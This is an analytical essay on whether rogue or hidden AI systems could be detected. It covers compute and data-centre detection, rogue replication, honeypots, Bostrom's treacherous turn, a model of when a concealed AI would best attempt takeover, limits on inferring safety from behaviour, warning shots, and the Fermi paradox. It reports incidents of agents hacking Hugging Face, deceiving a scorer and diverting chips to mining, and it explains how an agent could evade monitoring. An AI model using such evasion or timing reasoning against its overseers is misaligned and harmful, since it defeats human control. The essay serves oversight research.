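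People who work on a secret project can reveal it even if the building looks ordinary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways to check compliance, and three of them depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1% chance of talking, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would talk. With five employees, the chance would be 5%. The 1% figure is invented, and the employees' decisions may not be independent, because fear of punishment could keep everyone silent.

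A large training run is hard to manage with five people. Teague and colleagues report that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. To fix many common faults, someone has to unplug a part or clean a cable. The need for these hands-on repairs is the main reason they consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place.

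### Why size matters so much

Larger data centres leave stronger traces, and fewer innocent sites leave similar ones. A 2023 survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If almost all of these were innocent, a test for secret AI facilities that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sites would produce about 3 to 13 false alarms among sites above 10 MW and 100 to 300 among sites above 0.1 MW.

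| Size of facility | Approximate H100-equivalents | Innocent sites of at least that size | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 MW | 100,000 | 200 (assumed) | 2 |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 335–1,325 | 3–13 |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | 1,325–30,000 | 13–300 |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | 10,000–30,000 | 100–300 |
| 0.1 MW, counting other steady users of power | 100 | 1 million (assumed) | 10,000 |

The table is illustrative, since the error rate is invented and a real test is unlikely to be equally accurate at every size. The survey probably undercounted, and companies have built many data centres since. But the differences between the rows are so large that they would remain despite quite big errors. Inspectors could visit 13 suspicious buildings but not 10,000, and if only one secret facility existed, even a test that never missed it would raise 10,000 false alarms for one correct detection.

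Combining tests greatly reduces false alarms. If checks of satellite images and electricity records each wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sites, and their errors were independent, both would flag only about three of 30,000. But their errors would often coincide, because a cold-storage warehouse, for example, has large chillers and uses electricity steadily.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that people could still find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. If someone did try to hide them, they say, we could not rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their reading of the public evidence seems reasonable, though they acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis.

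A developer could also split one large cluster into many small ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers training across sites with at most 16 H100-equivalents each, linked by home internet connections. Each site would draw about as much power as 20 American households. But *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* explains that in one common method every site must hold a complete copy of the model, which limits the model's size. The developer then needs more computing power to reach the same performance.

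Dividing the cluster also creates more places where something can go wrong. Housing 10,000 H100-equivalents would take 625 such sites. If each had an independent 1% chance of discovery, investigators would almost certainly find at least one. Whether that exposed the others would depend on what the sites shared, such as a supplier or a bank account.

### Machines that somebody else owns

All these studies concern states or companies that build in secret, but an AI system could rent chips instead. If it rented 1,000 chips in an existing 100 MW data centre, the building would look the same from above, and the chip records would still show every chip in its proper place. The site's electricity use would change by about 1%, or not at all if another customer would otherwise have used the chips.

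A single copy of a leading model also needs very little power by these standards. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about how to detect AI systems outside human control. One, a cybersecurity director, said that the most capable systems need at least eight to sixteen chips, and some designs need 72 or more. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kW, one five-hundredth of the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

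The useful traces are then commercial and digital, and who can see them depends on how the agent runs.

| Where the agent runs | Main traces | Who can see them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On rented cloud computers | Bills, customer identity, account activity, load on the machines | The cloud provider and the account holder |
| On a local computer, using a model over the internet | Connections to the model company's servers | The model company and network operators |
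| Entirely on a local or hijacked computer | Unusual load and changes to files | The machine's owner, if they look |

An agent's spending becomes easier to notice as it uses more chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, sixteen chips cost about $35,000 a month and 10,000 chips cost about $263 million a year. A cloud company would expect to know who was paying that much, although the agent could divide the purchase among many accounts. An agent that uses a commercial model over the internet can spend so little that few people would investigate the bill. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active one might produce five million tokens (words or parts of words) a day for around $75.

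An agent that steals computing power pays nothing for it, but it uses machines that someone else wanted. After ROME diverted training chips to mining, SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, published advice to treat unexplained jumps in resource use as a warning, particularly when the agent's performance jumps at the same time. It also advised enforcing limits outside the software the agent controls, so that the agent could not take extra chips. Such limits don't depend on anyone noticing an alert or interpreting it correctly.

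The same cybersecurity director called monitoring traffic to the model companies' servers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The reasoning is that few companies can run the most capable models, so an agent that depends on one has to contact them. But many ordinary programs also contact these servers, and Bollinger and colleagues accept that the volume of traffic alone means little. An agent running a downloaded model on its own machines would not create this traffic. Bollinger and colleagues add that the cloud providers and model companies best placed to see such activity are not the organisations now watching for AI risks. Their billing departments may therefore already hold information that would expose a rogue agent, but have no reason to look for it.

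### Rogue replication

In 2024 METR analysed whether AI agents could spread without human control, which it called rogue replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on that work, says such an agent would have to earn money, acquire computing power, install copies of itself, and adapt when people or security measures got in the way. METR found no "decisive barriers" to such agents multiplying to a large scale, but its researchers disagreed about whether they could grow past the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips.

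A building with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 10 MW, roughly the level at which satellite images become useful for detection. The same number spread across rented machines would be about one in every 2,000 of the world's leading AI chips, and neither satellites nor utilities would detect them. The agents would still have to pay about $263 million a year or take over many machines without their owners objecting. Growth beyond that size therefore looks difficult, but mainly for commercial reasons, which could change if such agents became good at earning or stealing money.

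Evidence since then is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) said that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud providers use. Models have improved quickly since, so this may no longer be true. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models have copied themselves in tests, though a leading model would also have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and might need much more hardware. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents could get access to other people's computers, but gave little evidence that they could keep that access.

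Finding one copy of a dangerous model might not be enough. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster, and warns that authorities would find it extremely difficult to confirm that no other copies existed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that copies better at avoiding detection would outlast the others, even if no agent planned this. Such selection requires variation among the copies. Exact copies of one model differ only in their instructions, memories and surroundings, so the effect might be weak unless agents could also retrain or modify themselves.

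### Traps for rogue agents

Investigators could also set traps, or honeypots, for rogue agents. *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, an essay on an online forum, proposes services that would be valuable to a rogue agent but of little use to ordinary customers, such as a cloud company that appears to ask for no identification but secretly records everything its customers do. Simple traps would catch crude agents, while harder ones would show whether more capable agents had appeared. The essay suggests setting the traps early, to learn how much activity they attract before rogue agents are common.

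A trap may produce far fewer false alarms than a search because most innocent people never touch it, but that depends heavily on the bait. Human criminals also want computers without identity checks, so if a service offering them attracted mostly fraudsters, investigators would still have to work out who or what was using it. A fake password that no legitimate user has reason to try is better bait. If the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents used had been bait, their first use could have raised an alarm.

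The essay concedes that a superintelligent system would probably recognise the traps, and commenters noted that public discussions of them may end up in future models' training data. One reply is that an agent that suspects traps must check every offer, including genuine ones, which would slow it down. A reckless agent that skipped these checks would be more likely to get caught.

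## Whether such a system would hide, and what its behaviour would reveal

A rogue agent running on a few rented chips would leave no trace that a satellite or an electricity company could detect. It might be even harder to notice if it took nothing extra for now, did its job well, and waited until nobody could stop it. Whether it would wait depends on what it could gain and what it would risk by waiting.

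### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical period in which driverless vehicles crash less often and military robots hit fewer bystanders as their software improves. The public concludes that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. A research group then tests a much more general system in a sandbox, finds that it cooperates and shows good judgement, and releases it, with disastrous results.

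While a system is weak, cooperating with people serves almost any goal it might have, because they can switch it off or change it if it misbehaves. Once it is strong enough to overcome their resistance, it can achieve more by pursuing its goals directly. Bostrom called this change in behaviour, which happens without any change in goals, a treacherous turn. *Treacherous Turn*, an article on the Alignment Forum, adds that a weak system may also prefer to trade with others because it cannot yet take what it wants by force.

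Bostrom warned against interpreting the treacherous turn too narrowly. A system might not mind being shut down if it expected its makers to build a successor with a similar goal. The turn could also happen without the system planning it. Suppose a system's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and making money, which pleases everyone. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Before then, it had nothing to hide and could have honestly told its developers that it meant no harm.

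Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a smarter-than-human AI would by default have a strong incentive to conceal its plans until people could no longer respond. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that it might escape onto other computers before its developers knew it could. Yampolskiy suggests in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that, because software does not age, a system could instead spend decades becoming part of power grids, banks and hospitals, until people depended on it too heavily to resist.

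The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool an automatic scorer and hardly considered the people who might be watching. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, argues that this focus probably depended on context. The agents based their idea of the scorer on a research paper, and Cotra thinks they would probably have worked just as hard to avoid human attention if the paper had described human reviewers. Nobody has tested this. The agents did try to deceive whatever they believed would mark them down, which fits the incentive behind Bostrom's argument, but they showed much less sign of the patience it also requires.

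### What hiding costs

In *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, Turchin argues that an escaped AI would have to hide, improve itself, and gather resources such as money, computing power and allies, and that these tasks would interfere with one another. Large training runs would make the AI easier to notice, but without them it would have no advantage over other AIs. Gathering resources would also attract attention and take time away from self-improvement.

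Turchin thinks the AI would be too slow if it did the three jobs one at a time, because AI companies would be openly improving their own systems in the meantime. He describes a rogue AI as another AI start-up, but one that also has to hide its owners and its aims. On this view, a more dangerous rival is an AI that never escapes but convinces a powerful company owner that it is on their side, so that the owner willingly gives it all the computing power it wants.

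One reader replied that large training runs are easy to keep secret, since the public knows nothing about the training runs of several smaller AI companies. Turchin answered that the firms providing their data centres presumably know who the customers are. Both points seem right. The companies can keep their training private because they are lawful customers with names and bank accounts, and a rogue AI would need someone to be the customer on its behalf. Hiding would also be easier for a system that needs little computing power.

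Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, consider a company, Alpha, that spends a trillion dollars building an AI called Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. Alpha would begin with between 100 and a million times as many resources as the escaped copy. Xu and Shulman therefore doubt the simple argument that the escaped copy would win because Alpha bears the "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to keep its own copy under control.

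They compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, one ten-thousandth of the fund's money. If the employee's wealth doubled each year relative to the fund's, catching up would take about 13 years. A commenter pointed out that it would take far longer at ordinary investment returns. If the fund earned 5% a year and the employee 10%, it would take nearly two centuries.

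But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, which other funds would pay for. Similarly, Alice has its own weights, which may be the most valuable thing Alpha owns. Xu and Shulman suppose that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times what it cost to train, and that a second seller would halve the profits and get 10% to 50% of the market. They conclude that a competitor might pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion for the weights. Their assumptions seem to give an upper figure of $750 billion, and another commenter thought that competition would cut profits by much more than half. Even the lower figure would remove much of Alice's disadvantage.

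But selling would also have drawbacks. The buyer would know that Alice had escaped, control the copy it had bought, and have less reason to pay for the same weights again. The price would also fall as soon as another company trained a better model.

Several readers objected to measuring the contest in resources. Donald Hobson argued that resources can be stolen or turned against their owner, and Daniel Kokotajlo pointed to the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors who defeated far larger powers. OpenAI's agents partly support Hobson's point, since they used Hugging Face's machines without buying anything, though only for a few days. By contrast, the physicist Shahin Kaveh (2026) argues in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that these scenarios treat the physical world as if it were a computer to hack. Kaveh argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes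 a long time, and that a coordinated global operation could not be prepared without being detected.

### When would it pay to act?

A simple model shows how these pressures combine. All the numbers in it are invented, and it is only an illustration. Suppose a hidden system grows stronger month by month, so that an attempt to seize power after *t* months would succeed with probability 1 − e<sup>−*at*</sup>. At *a* = 0.1, the odds are about even after seven months. Meanwhile people detect it at a constant monthly rate *h*, and detection ends its chances. Its overall chance of success is the chance that it is still hidden at time *t*, multiplied by the chance that the attempt then works:

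$$S(t)=e^{-ht}\left(1-e^{-at}\right)$$

Waiting helps as long as the growing strength of the attempt outweighs the accumulating risk of detection. The two balance at

$$t^*=\frac{1}{a}\ln\left(1+\frac{a}{h}\right)$$

With *a* fixed at 0.1, the results are as follows, with percentages rounded:

| Monthly rate of detection, *h* | Best time to act | People detect it first | It acts and fails | It acts and succeeds |
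| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 24 months | 21% | 7% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 11 months | 42% | 19% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 4 months | 56% | 30% | 15% |

Better monitoring helps by catching more systems before they act and by giving the rest a reason to act sooner, while they are weaker. It also makes failed attempts more common, at least over this range.

Yampolskiy's patient system would need unusual conditions. Even if *h* were only 0.001, a system with *a* = 0.1 would act in less than four years. For it to wait 20 years, *a* would also have to be only 0.01, so that the system grew very slowly and people had a very low chance of noticing it. Gradual human dependence on AI might meet these conditions. But METR concluded that the agents inside AI companies in early 2026 could not have avoided human detection indefinitely.

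The model treats *a* and *h* as separate, but Turchin argues that growth itself attracts attention. The best chance of success depends only on the ratio of *a* to *h*. If a system grew twice as fast and people were therefore twice as likely to notice it, its best chance would stay the same, and it would reach it in half the time. If doubling its growth made detection four times as likely, its best chance would fall from 38% to 25%.

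The calculation also leaves out rivals and replacement. AI companies regularly retire old models, and a hidden system that relied on its owner's computers might not survive being replaced. If *h* is 0.05 and the monthly rate of replacement is 0.15, which means replacement after about seven months on average, the two risks add up to 0.2. The system should then act after four months instead of 11, even though monitoring has not improved. This assumes that the system cares whether it achieves the goal itself. Bostrom's system expects its successor to share its goal, so the risk of replacement would give it no reason to hurry. A rival could end the system's chances as replacement would, or make each month's growth worth less.

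The system would also have to know *h*. If it believed that *h* was 0.05 when the true rate was 0.2, it would wait 11 months and succeed about 7% of the time, half as often as it could have. If it made the opposite mistake, it would act after four months and succeed 27% of the time instead of 38%. It would have trouble checking its estimate, because it could observe only that nobody had stopped it yet. People might already have noticed it and be watching, and trying to find out might give it away.

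Finally, the system may do well enough by cooperating honestly. If cooperation would bring it half the value of a successful takeover, and a failed takeover would bring it nothing, then cooperation has a higher expected value than the best plan in both the 38% and the 15% cases. A treacherous turn therefore requires a system that has a lot to gain from it and whose goals conflict with ours.

### What good behaviour can reveal

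If a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong, its good behaviour may seem to be no evidence that it is safe. The legal scholar John Danaher compared Bostrom's reasoning to sceptical theism, the view that suffering is no evidence against God because God may have reasons for it that people cannot grasp. Similarly, Bostrom's argument seems to imply that an AI could pass every test and still be suspect.

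The comparison is fair against anyone who says that tests can never matter. But a deceptive system would have to keep up its act, so good behaviour is evidence of honesty to the extent that a deceptive system might slip. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a system is deceptive. If a deceptive system would never slip, that figure stays at 10% however many tests the system passes. If it had an independent 5% chance of slipping in each test, and an honest system never failed, 50 clean results would bring the figure below 1%. But the chances of slipping are unlikely to be independent, and they probably fall as systems become more capable.

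A deeper difficulty is that the same behaviour fits several goals. The office agent that sorts invoices might report its own mistakes because it values honesty, because it gets better marks for doing so, or because it wants the manager to trust it with more. An agent with any of these motives would behave the same way while the manager is checking. But one that wants better marks might stop reporting mistakes when nobody is marking its work, and one that wants more trust would keep reporting them until it had the access it wanted.

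Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer under favourable conditions. Their agent has an internal model of the world and always picks the action it expects to score best. The observer can see the score, which lies between 0 and 1, and has plenty of data on what follows each action. The agent's beliefs about the results of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it, a condition they call grounding. The observer must then predict what the agent will do in a new environment. The observer can rule out an action only if some alternative would look better to the agent under every internal model that fits the data.

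Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original setting, two in five patients have one type of blood pressure and the rest have another. In the first group, A works for half the patients and B works for all of them. In the second group, each treatment works for a third of the patients. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients taking another drug, which gives them all the first type of blood pressure. B worked at least as well as A in both groups, so the obvious prediction seems to be that the AI will choose B.

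The AI might choose either treatment. Nobody has seen how the second group, which makes up 60% of patients, would respond once a drug had changed their blood pressure. The data are consistent with either treatment working for all of them or none, so A could help anywhere from 20% to 80% of all patients, and B from 40% to 100%. The expected advantage of B over A therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and an observer cannot tell which value the AI has settled on.

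In the simplest case, where the agent has no further information about the individual patient, an observer can rule out action *d*\* if, for some other action *d*,

$$P_d(z)\,\mathbb E_d[Y\mid z]\;>\;P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb E_{d^*}[Y\mid z]+1-P_{d^*}(z)$$

Here $z$ is the condition that will hold in the new environment, $P_d(z)$ is how often it held in the old one when the agent chose $d$, and $\mathbb E_d[Y\mid z]$ is the average score in those cases. The left side is the lowest average score $d$ could give, and the right side is the highest $d^*$ could give. For B against A, the two sides are 0.4 and 0.8, so the test fails. The observer could rule out A if the success rates within each group were the same but more than two thirds of the original patients had the first type of blood pressure.

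The same formula suggests why tests reveal so little about a treacherous turn. Let $z$ be the condition that nobody can stop the system. Developers have rarely, if ever, observed a system in that condition. As that condition's share of the data approaches zero, the left side of the formula approaches 0 and the right side approaches 1, so the observer can rule out nothing. Bellot and colleagues prove a similar result for a new environment that differs in a completely unspecified way.

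Behaviour is harder to learn from when the observer does not know the agent's goal. Without some assumption linking that goal to the measured score, behaviour again rules out nothing. Even with such an assumption, we can learn only a little from it. For example, if the medical AI's own idea of health agrees with the measured one at least 90% of the time when the measured result is good, the advantage of B lies between −0.64 and 0.82.

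These are limits on what behaviour can prove, and a system that might do something is not necessarily likely to do it. The observer can also narrow the range by watching the agent in several environments, or by learning something about how it represents causes and effects. Developers know how they trained a system and can often read its reasoning. Such evidence seems more useful here than another hundred good test results, unless the system has learned to make its reasoning look innocent.

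### Would failed attempts give warning?

Many people have hoped that AI systems would try something dangerous and fail before any could succeed. Fortune (2026) reported that some AI security experts expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979. But the Institute for Security and Technology expected people to lose control gradually and then suddenly, without an obvious warning, in *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), published five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

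The timing model partly supports the hopeful view. Even a system that calculates perfectly would act and fail 19% of the time when *h* is 0.05, because waiting for certainty is too risky. Systems that misjudge their chances, expect to be replaced, or care only about the task in hand would act sooner. OpenAI's agents cared only about the task in hand, so they are poor evidence of how a patient system would behave, though they are a useful warning of how much such agents can already do.

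Cotra is more pessimistic about what comes next. She wrote, in a post quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", through a takeover of the AI company itself. She expected that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, the leading agents would probably be able to set up a covert and lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. That deployment could then recruit each newer model and gain influence as the company handed more of its work to AI.

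Cotra also thinks the attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Later agents will probably pay more attention to people than OpenAI's did, so a worse incident might be harder to see. When the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that AI research might take longer to automate, she agreed that more time would give people more chances to notice a rogue deployment, but was not sure they would.

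The forecast will be hard to check. If somebody finds a rogue deployment by February, it will show that agents could start one but not that they could keep it hidden. If nobody finds one, Cotra could still be right. Patel faced the same problem when he wrote that the public evidence was consistent with OpenAI's agents having already set up a persistent deployment. He doubted that they had "because we'd see the fires from space by now", but a system that intended to wait would not have caused any visible damage.

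Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, replies to Cotra that breaking into computers is very far from defeating an army. An AI would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten commanders into standing down. Steckler once commanded an army company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and says that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with full control of the internet and the power grid. Armed forces also change slowly. The US military used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler thinks an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles but is unlikely to overcome them all, and expects the world to grow more alert to the danger meanwhile.

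This is a strong reply to the last step of Cotra's story, but it applies much less to the first steps, which take place inside a company that already runs on software. A rogue deployment could do a lot of damage without ever defeating an army. Steckler also expects alertness to grow, but that depends on further incidents coming to light, which Cotra doubts.

People also have to take a warning seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that companies dismissed tests in which models planned to steal their own weights, saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points to JadePuffer, which the security company Sysdig identified in July 2026 as apparently the first attacker to use AI to run a ransomware operation from start to finish. Most people working on AI policy missed the report. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says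 that even the Hugging Face attack, which caused international concern, has not had the attention it deserves.

Others think the warning has been misread. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures other important issues. Lawfare describes OpenAI's response as an example of what the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype", in which warnings about a technology also advertise its power, though it does not suggest that OpenAI staged the attack. These are reasonable cautions about language, but the attack was still real, and one can blame OpenAI's poor containment and still worry about what its agents did once they were out.

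The attack led OpenAI to tighten its monitoring. Ethan Perez, who leads the alignment team at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, also took it as a warning. He said that no company had a robust solution and that the right response was to act as if the incident "had happened to us". But Cotra cautions that a careless response could make the next warning less likely. If a monitor catches some of the cheating in training and developers discard only those episodes, training will reward the cheating that the monitor missed. Something similar can happen if a company retires a model that misbehaved and adjusts its methods until the next one looks better, since the new methods may have removed the problem or only the signs of it.

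## The absence of visible expanding AI in space

AI agents are too new for us to know whether a machine that overpowered its makers would go on gathering resources. If there have been other civilisations, some may have built such machines millions of years ago, and we might be able to see the results from Earth, but nobody has seen any so far.

### The Great Filter

In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where all the aliens were. Bostrom (2008) notes in *Where Are They?* that our galaxy has about 100 billion stars and that many planetary systems are much older than ours. Self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years, a short time compared with the billions of years intelligent life took to evolve on Earth. The economist Robin Hanson concluded that something must make it extremely unlikely for a planet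 to produce a civilisation we could see, and called this barrier the Great Filter. It may be behind us, if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if nearly all civilisations like ours die out before they spread.

In a brief aside, Hanson rejected AI as a possible filter ahead of us, writing that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a post on LessWrong, develops the remark ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI). If instrumental convergence holds, a machine that killed its makers and used up their planet would have reason to move on to the next one. It would still be spreading after the civilisation was gone, so it would not explain why we see nothing spreading at all. One commenter wrote that researchers at the institute now called MIRI had always thought unfriendly AI made this absence more puzzling.

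### What an empty sky rules out

The number of expanding AI systems we should expect to see is a product:

$$N\times q\times e\times v$$

Here $N$ is the number of other civilisations near enough and old enough that we could have seen what became of them, $q$ is the chance that a civilisation builds an AI that replaces it, $e$ is the chance that such an AI expands into space, and $v$ is the chance that we would have noticed the expansion by now. The fact that we have seen no expanding AI is evidence that the product of these four numbers is small, but any of them could be the reason.

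Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are either 100 such civilisations or none, and that AI is either dangerous or safe. We start with even odds on both questions and treat them as independent. If AI is dangerous, $q$ and $e$ are each 50% and $v$ is 20%, so each civilisation has a 5% chance of producing an expansion we could see. If AI is safe, we would see nothing. With 100 civilisations and dangerous AI, the chance of seeing no expansion is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. In the other three cases it is 100%. By Bayes' rule, seeing no expansion lowers the probability that AI is dangerous from 50% to 33%.

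| Change to the example | Probability that AI is dangerous, given an empty sky |
| --- | --- |
| None | 33% |
| We would notice only 2% of expansions | 45% |
| The initial chance of 100 civilisations is 10% | 47% |
| We know that there are 100 civilisations | 0.6% |
| We know that there are none | 50% |
| Civilisations with safe AI expand just as visibly | 50% |

The LessWrong post bases its conclusion on the difference between knowing that civilisations are common and knowing that they are absent. The view that expanding AI is the main danger is hard to reconcile with a filter that is ahead of us, so someone who is sure of that view should think the filter is mostly behind us.

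The drop to 33% also assumes that civilisations with safe AI stay out of sight. That is doubtful, because resources are useful for humane projects too, and Bostrom points out that most resources are in space. If civilisations with safe AI and those with dangerous AI expand equally visibly, an empty sky is evidence that civilisations are rare, but not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### Expansion near the speed of light

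Several readers of the post replied that we would have little warning of a machine that spread at nearly the speed of light. If it started 100,000 light-years away and travelled at 99.9% of the speed of light, it would arrive only about 100 years after the first light from its expansion. At half the speed of light, the gap would be 100,000 years.

Consider all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now, and suppose that expansions are equally likely to start anywhere in space. If the machines travel at a fraction *s* of the speed of light, they would already have reached us from a fraction *s*³ of these starting points. We could see machines still on their way only from the remaining 1 − *s*³, which is 87.5% for *s* = 0.5, 27% for *s* = 0.9 and 3% for *s* = 0.99.

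Part of the reason the machines are not here already is that nobody could evolve on a planet they had taken apart, so every young civilisation finds itself somewhere they have not reached. But another commenter objected that if such expansions were common, most civilisations with empty skies would have arisen much earlier than ours, while there was still plenty of unoccupied space.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, argue that humans appeared early. They assume that advanced life requires several very unlikely steps in evolution. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *T* is proportional to *T*<sup>*n*</sup>. At their middle estimate of six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long therefore has 64 times the chance. Some small stars will last about two thousand times as long as the Sun. If the planets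 around these stars stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans are among the first 1% of advanced life to appear in nearly every version of the model.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that humans appeared early in the universe's history because there is a deadline for civilisations like ours to evolve. "Grabby" civilisations expand steadily, last indefinitely and visibly change the space they occupy. Once they have filled the universe, no newcomers can evolve in empty space. The model applies to both living things and machines, so a resource-gathering AI could count as a grabby civilisation.

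Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light and already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If they are right, expanding machines could already control nearly half the universe without us seeing them.

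But the high expansion speed is inferred from the empty sky, so it is not independent support for the model. The main evidence for grabby civilisations is that humans seem to have appeared early in the universe's history, which is much less striking if planets around small, long-lived stars cannot support advanced life. The model is more useful for showing that expanding civilisations could be common even though we see none than as evidence that any will reach us.

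### Machines that fail or stay at home

An AI might destroy its makers and then itself. *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, another LessWrong post, describes hypothetical machines whose goals contradict themselves or change whenever the machine examines them. Most would crash, but a few might become powerful before they broke down. A commenter objected that such a machine might already have launched simple self-copying probes, which would keep spreading without it.

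This explanation also has to hold in almost every case. If our galaxy had produced 100,000 such machines, each could have at most about a 1 in 144,000 chance of launching a successful probe for there to be even odds that none had done so. Bostrom similarly argues that any filter must destroy virtually all advanced civilisations, because a single survivor could fill the galaxy.

An AI might also have no use for other stars. One reader suggested a machine whose only goal is to stimulate its own reward signal, and Gallow's milk-fetcher would not need another solar system either. This seems plausible for many systems, but as a general explanation it has the same weakness as the last one, because one machine with an open-ended goal is enough to start an expansion.

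Or the machines might expand without our noticing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that civilisations visibly using the energy of a whole galaxy are rare or absent, but argues that this does not rule out quiet expansion by machines. It mentions a proposal by Davies and Wagner to look for alien artefacts in images of the Moon. The machines would give off heat, as computers on Earth do, so to stay unnoticed they would have to use little energy or use it where we have not looked. A machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would make far fewer under those limits.

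### Searches for waste heat

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for this heat. A civilisation could surround a star with a swarm of energy collectors, now called a Dyson sphere, which would dim the star's visible light and glow in the infrared. Dust around a star also glows in the infrared, so it can be mistaken for a Dyson sphere.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, used data from the WISE infrared space telescope to calculate the most waste heat each of 19,617 nearby galaxies could be emitting. If a search could have detected something in *N* galaxies but found nothing, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3/*N* of galaxies contain it, because a larger share would have produced at least one detection 95% of the time. Huang, Tao and Zhang concluded that at most about 0.016% of nearby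 galaxies turn more than 21% of the light of a galaxy like ours into heat at around room temperature.

This search could have missed a galaxy full of Dyson spheres, because it excluded galaxies whose colours suggested a burst of star formation or a black hole swallowing matter, and Dyson spheres would produce similar colours. Huang and colleagues found that including these galaxies hardly changed the limits. But their method treats all of a galaxy's infrared light as possible waste heat, so it can set a maximum for the galaxy's waste heat but cannot identify which galaxies might contain Dyson spheres.

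The latest search, published in August 2026, can do that. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 galaxies across 24 wavelength bands and looked for heat that these could not explain. In tests with artificial signals, they could detect collectors that captured as little as 4–5% of the starlight, at least in galaxies that form few new stars. They found no sign of collectors in any of the 129 galaxies. Because the sample is small, up to 2.6% of galaxies could still have collectors that capture a quarter of their starlight.

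Project Hephaistos, a search led from Uppsala University, looks at individual stars in our galaxy. Suazo and Zackrisson (2022), in *Project Hephaistos I*, calculated from a sample of about 270,000 stars within 330 light-years that fewer than about one in 50,000 could have a room-temperature Dyson sphere that was 90% complete. Suazo (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, then examined about five million stars for partial spheres and found seven candidates, all small red stars. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, added three more and found nothing in the stars themselves that explained the extra infrared light that had made them candidates.

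The explanation seems to be galaxies that happen to lie behind the stars. Radio observations had already shown this for one candidate. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) searched older images of the other nine and found strong evidence of a background object for two, weaker evidence for three, and no obvious sign for four.

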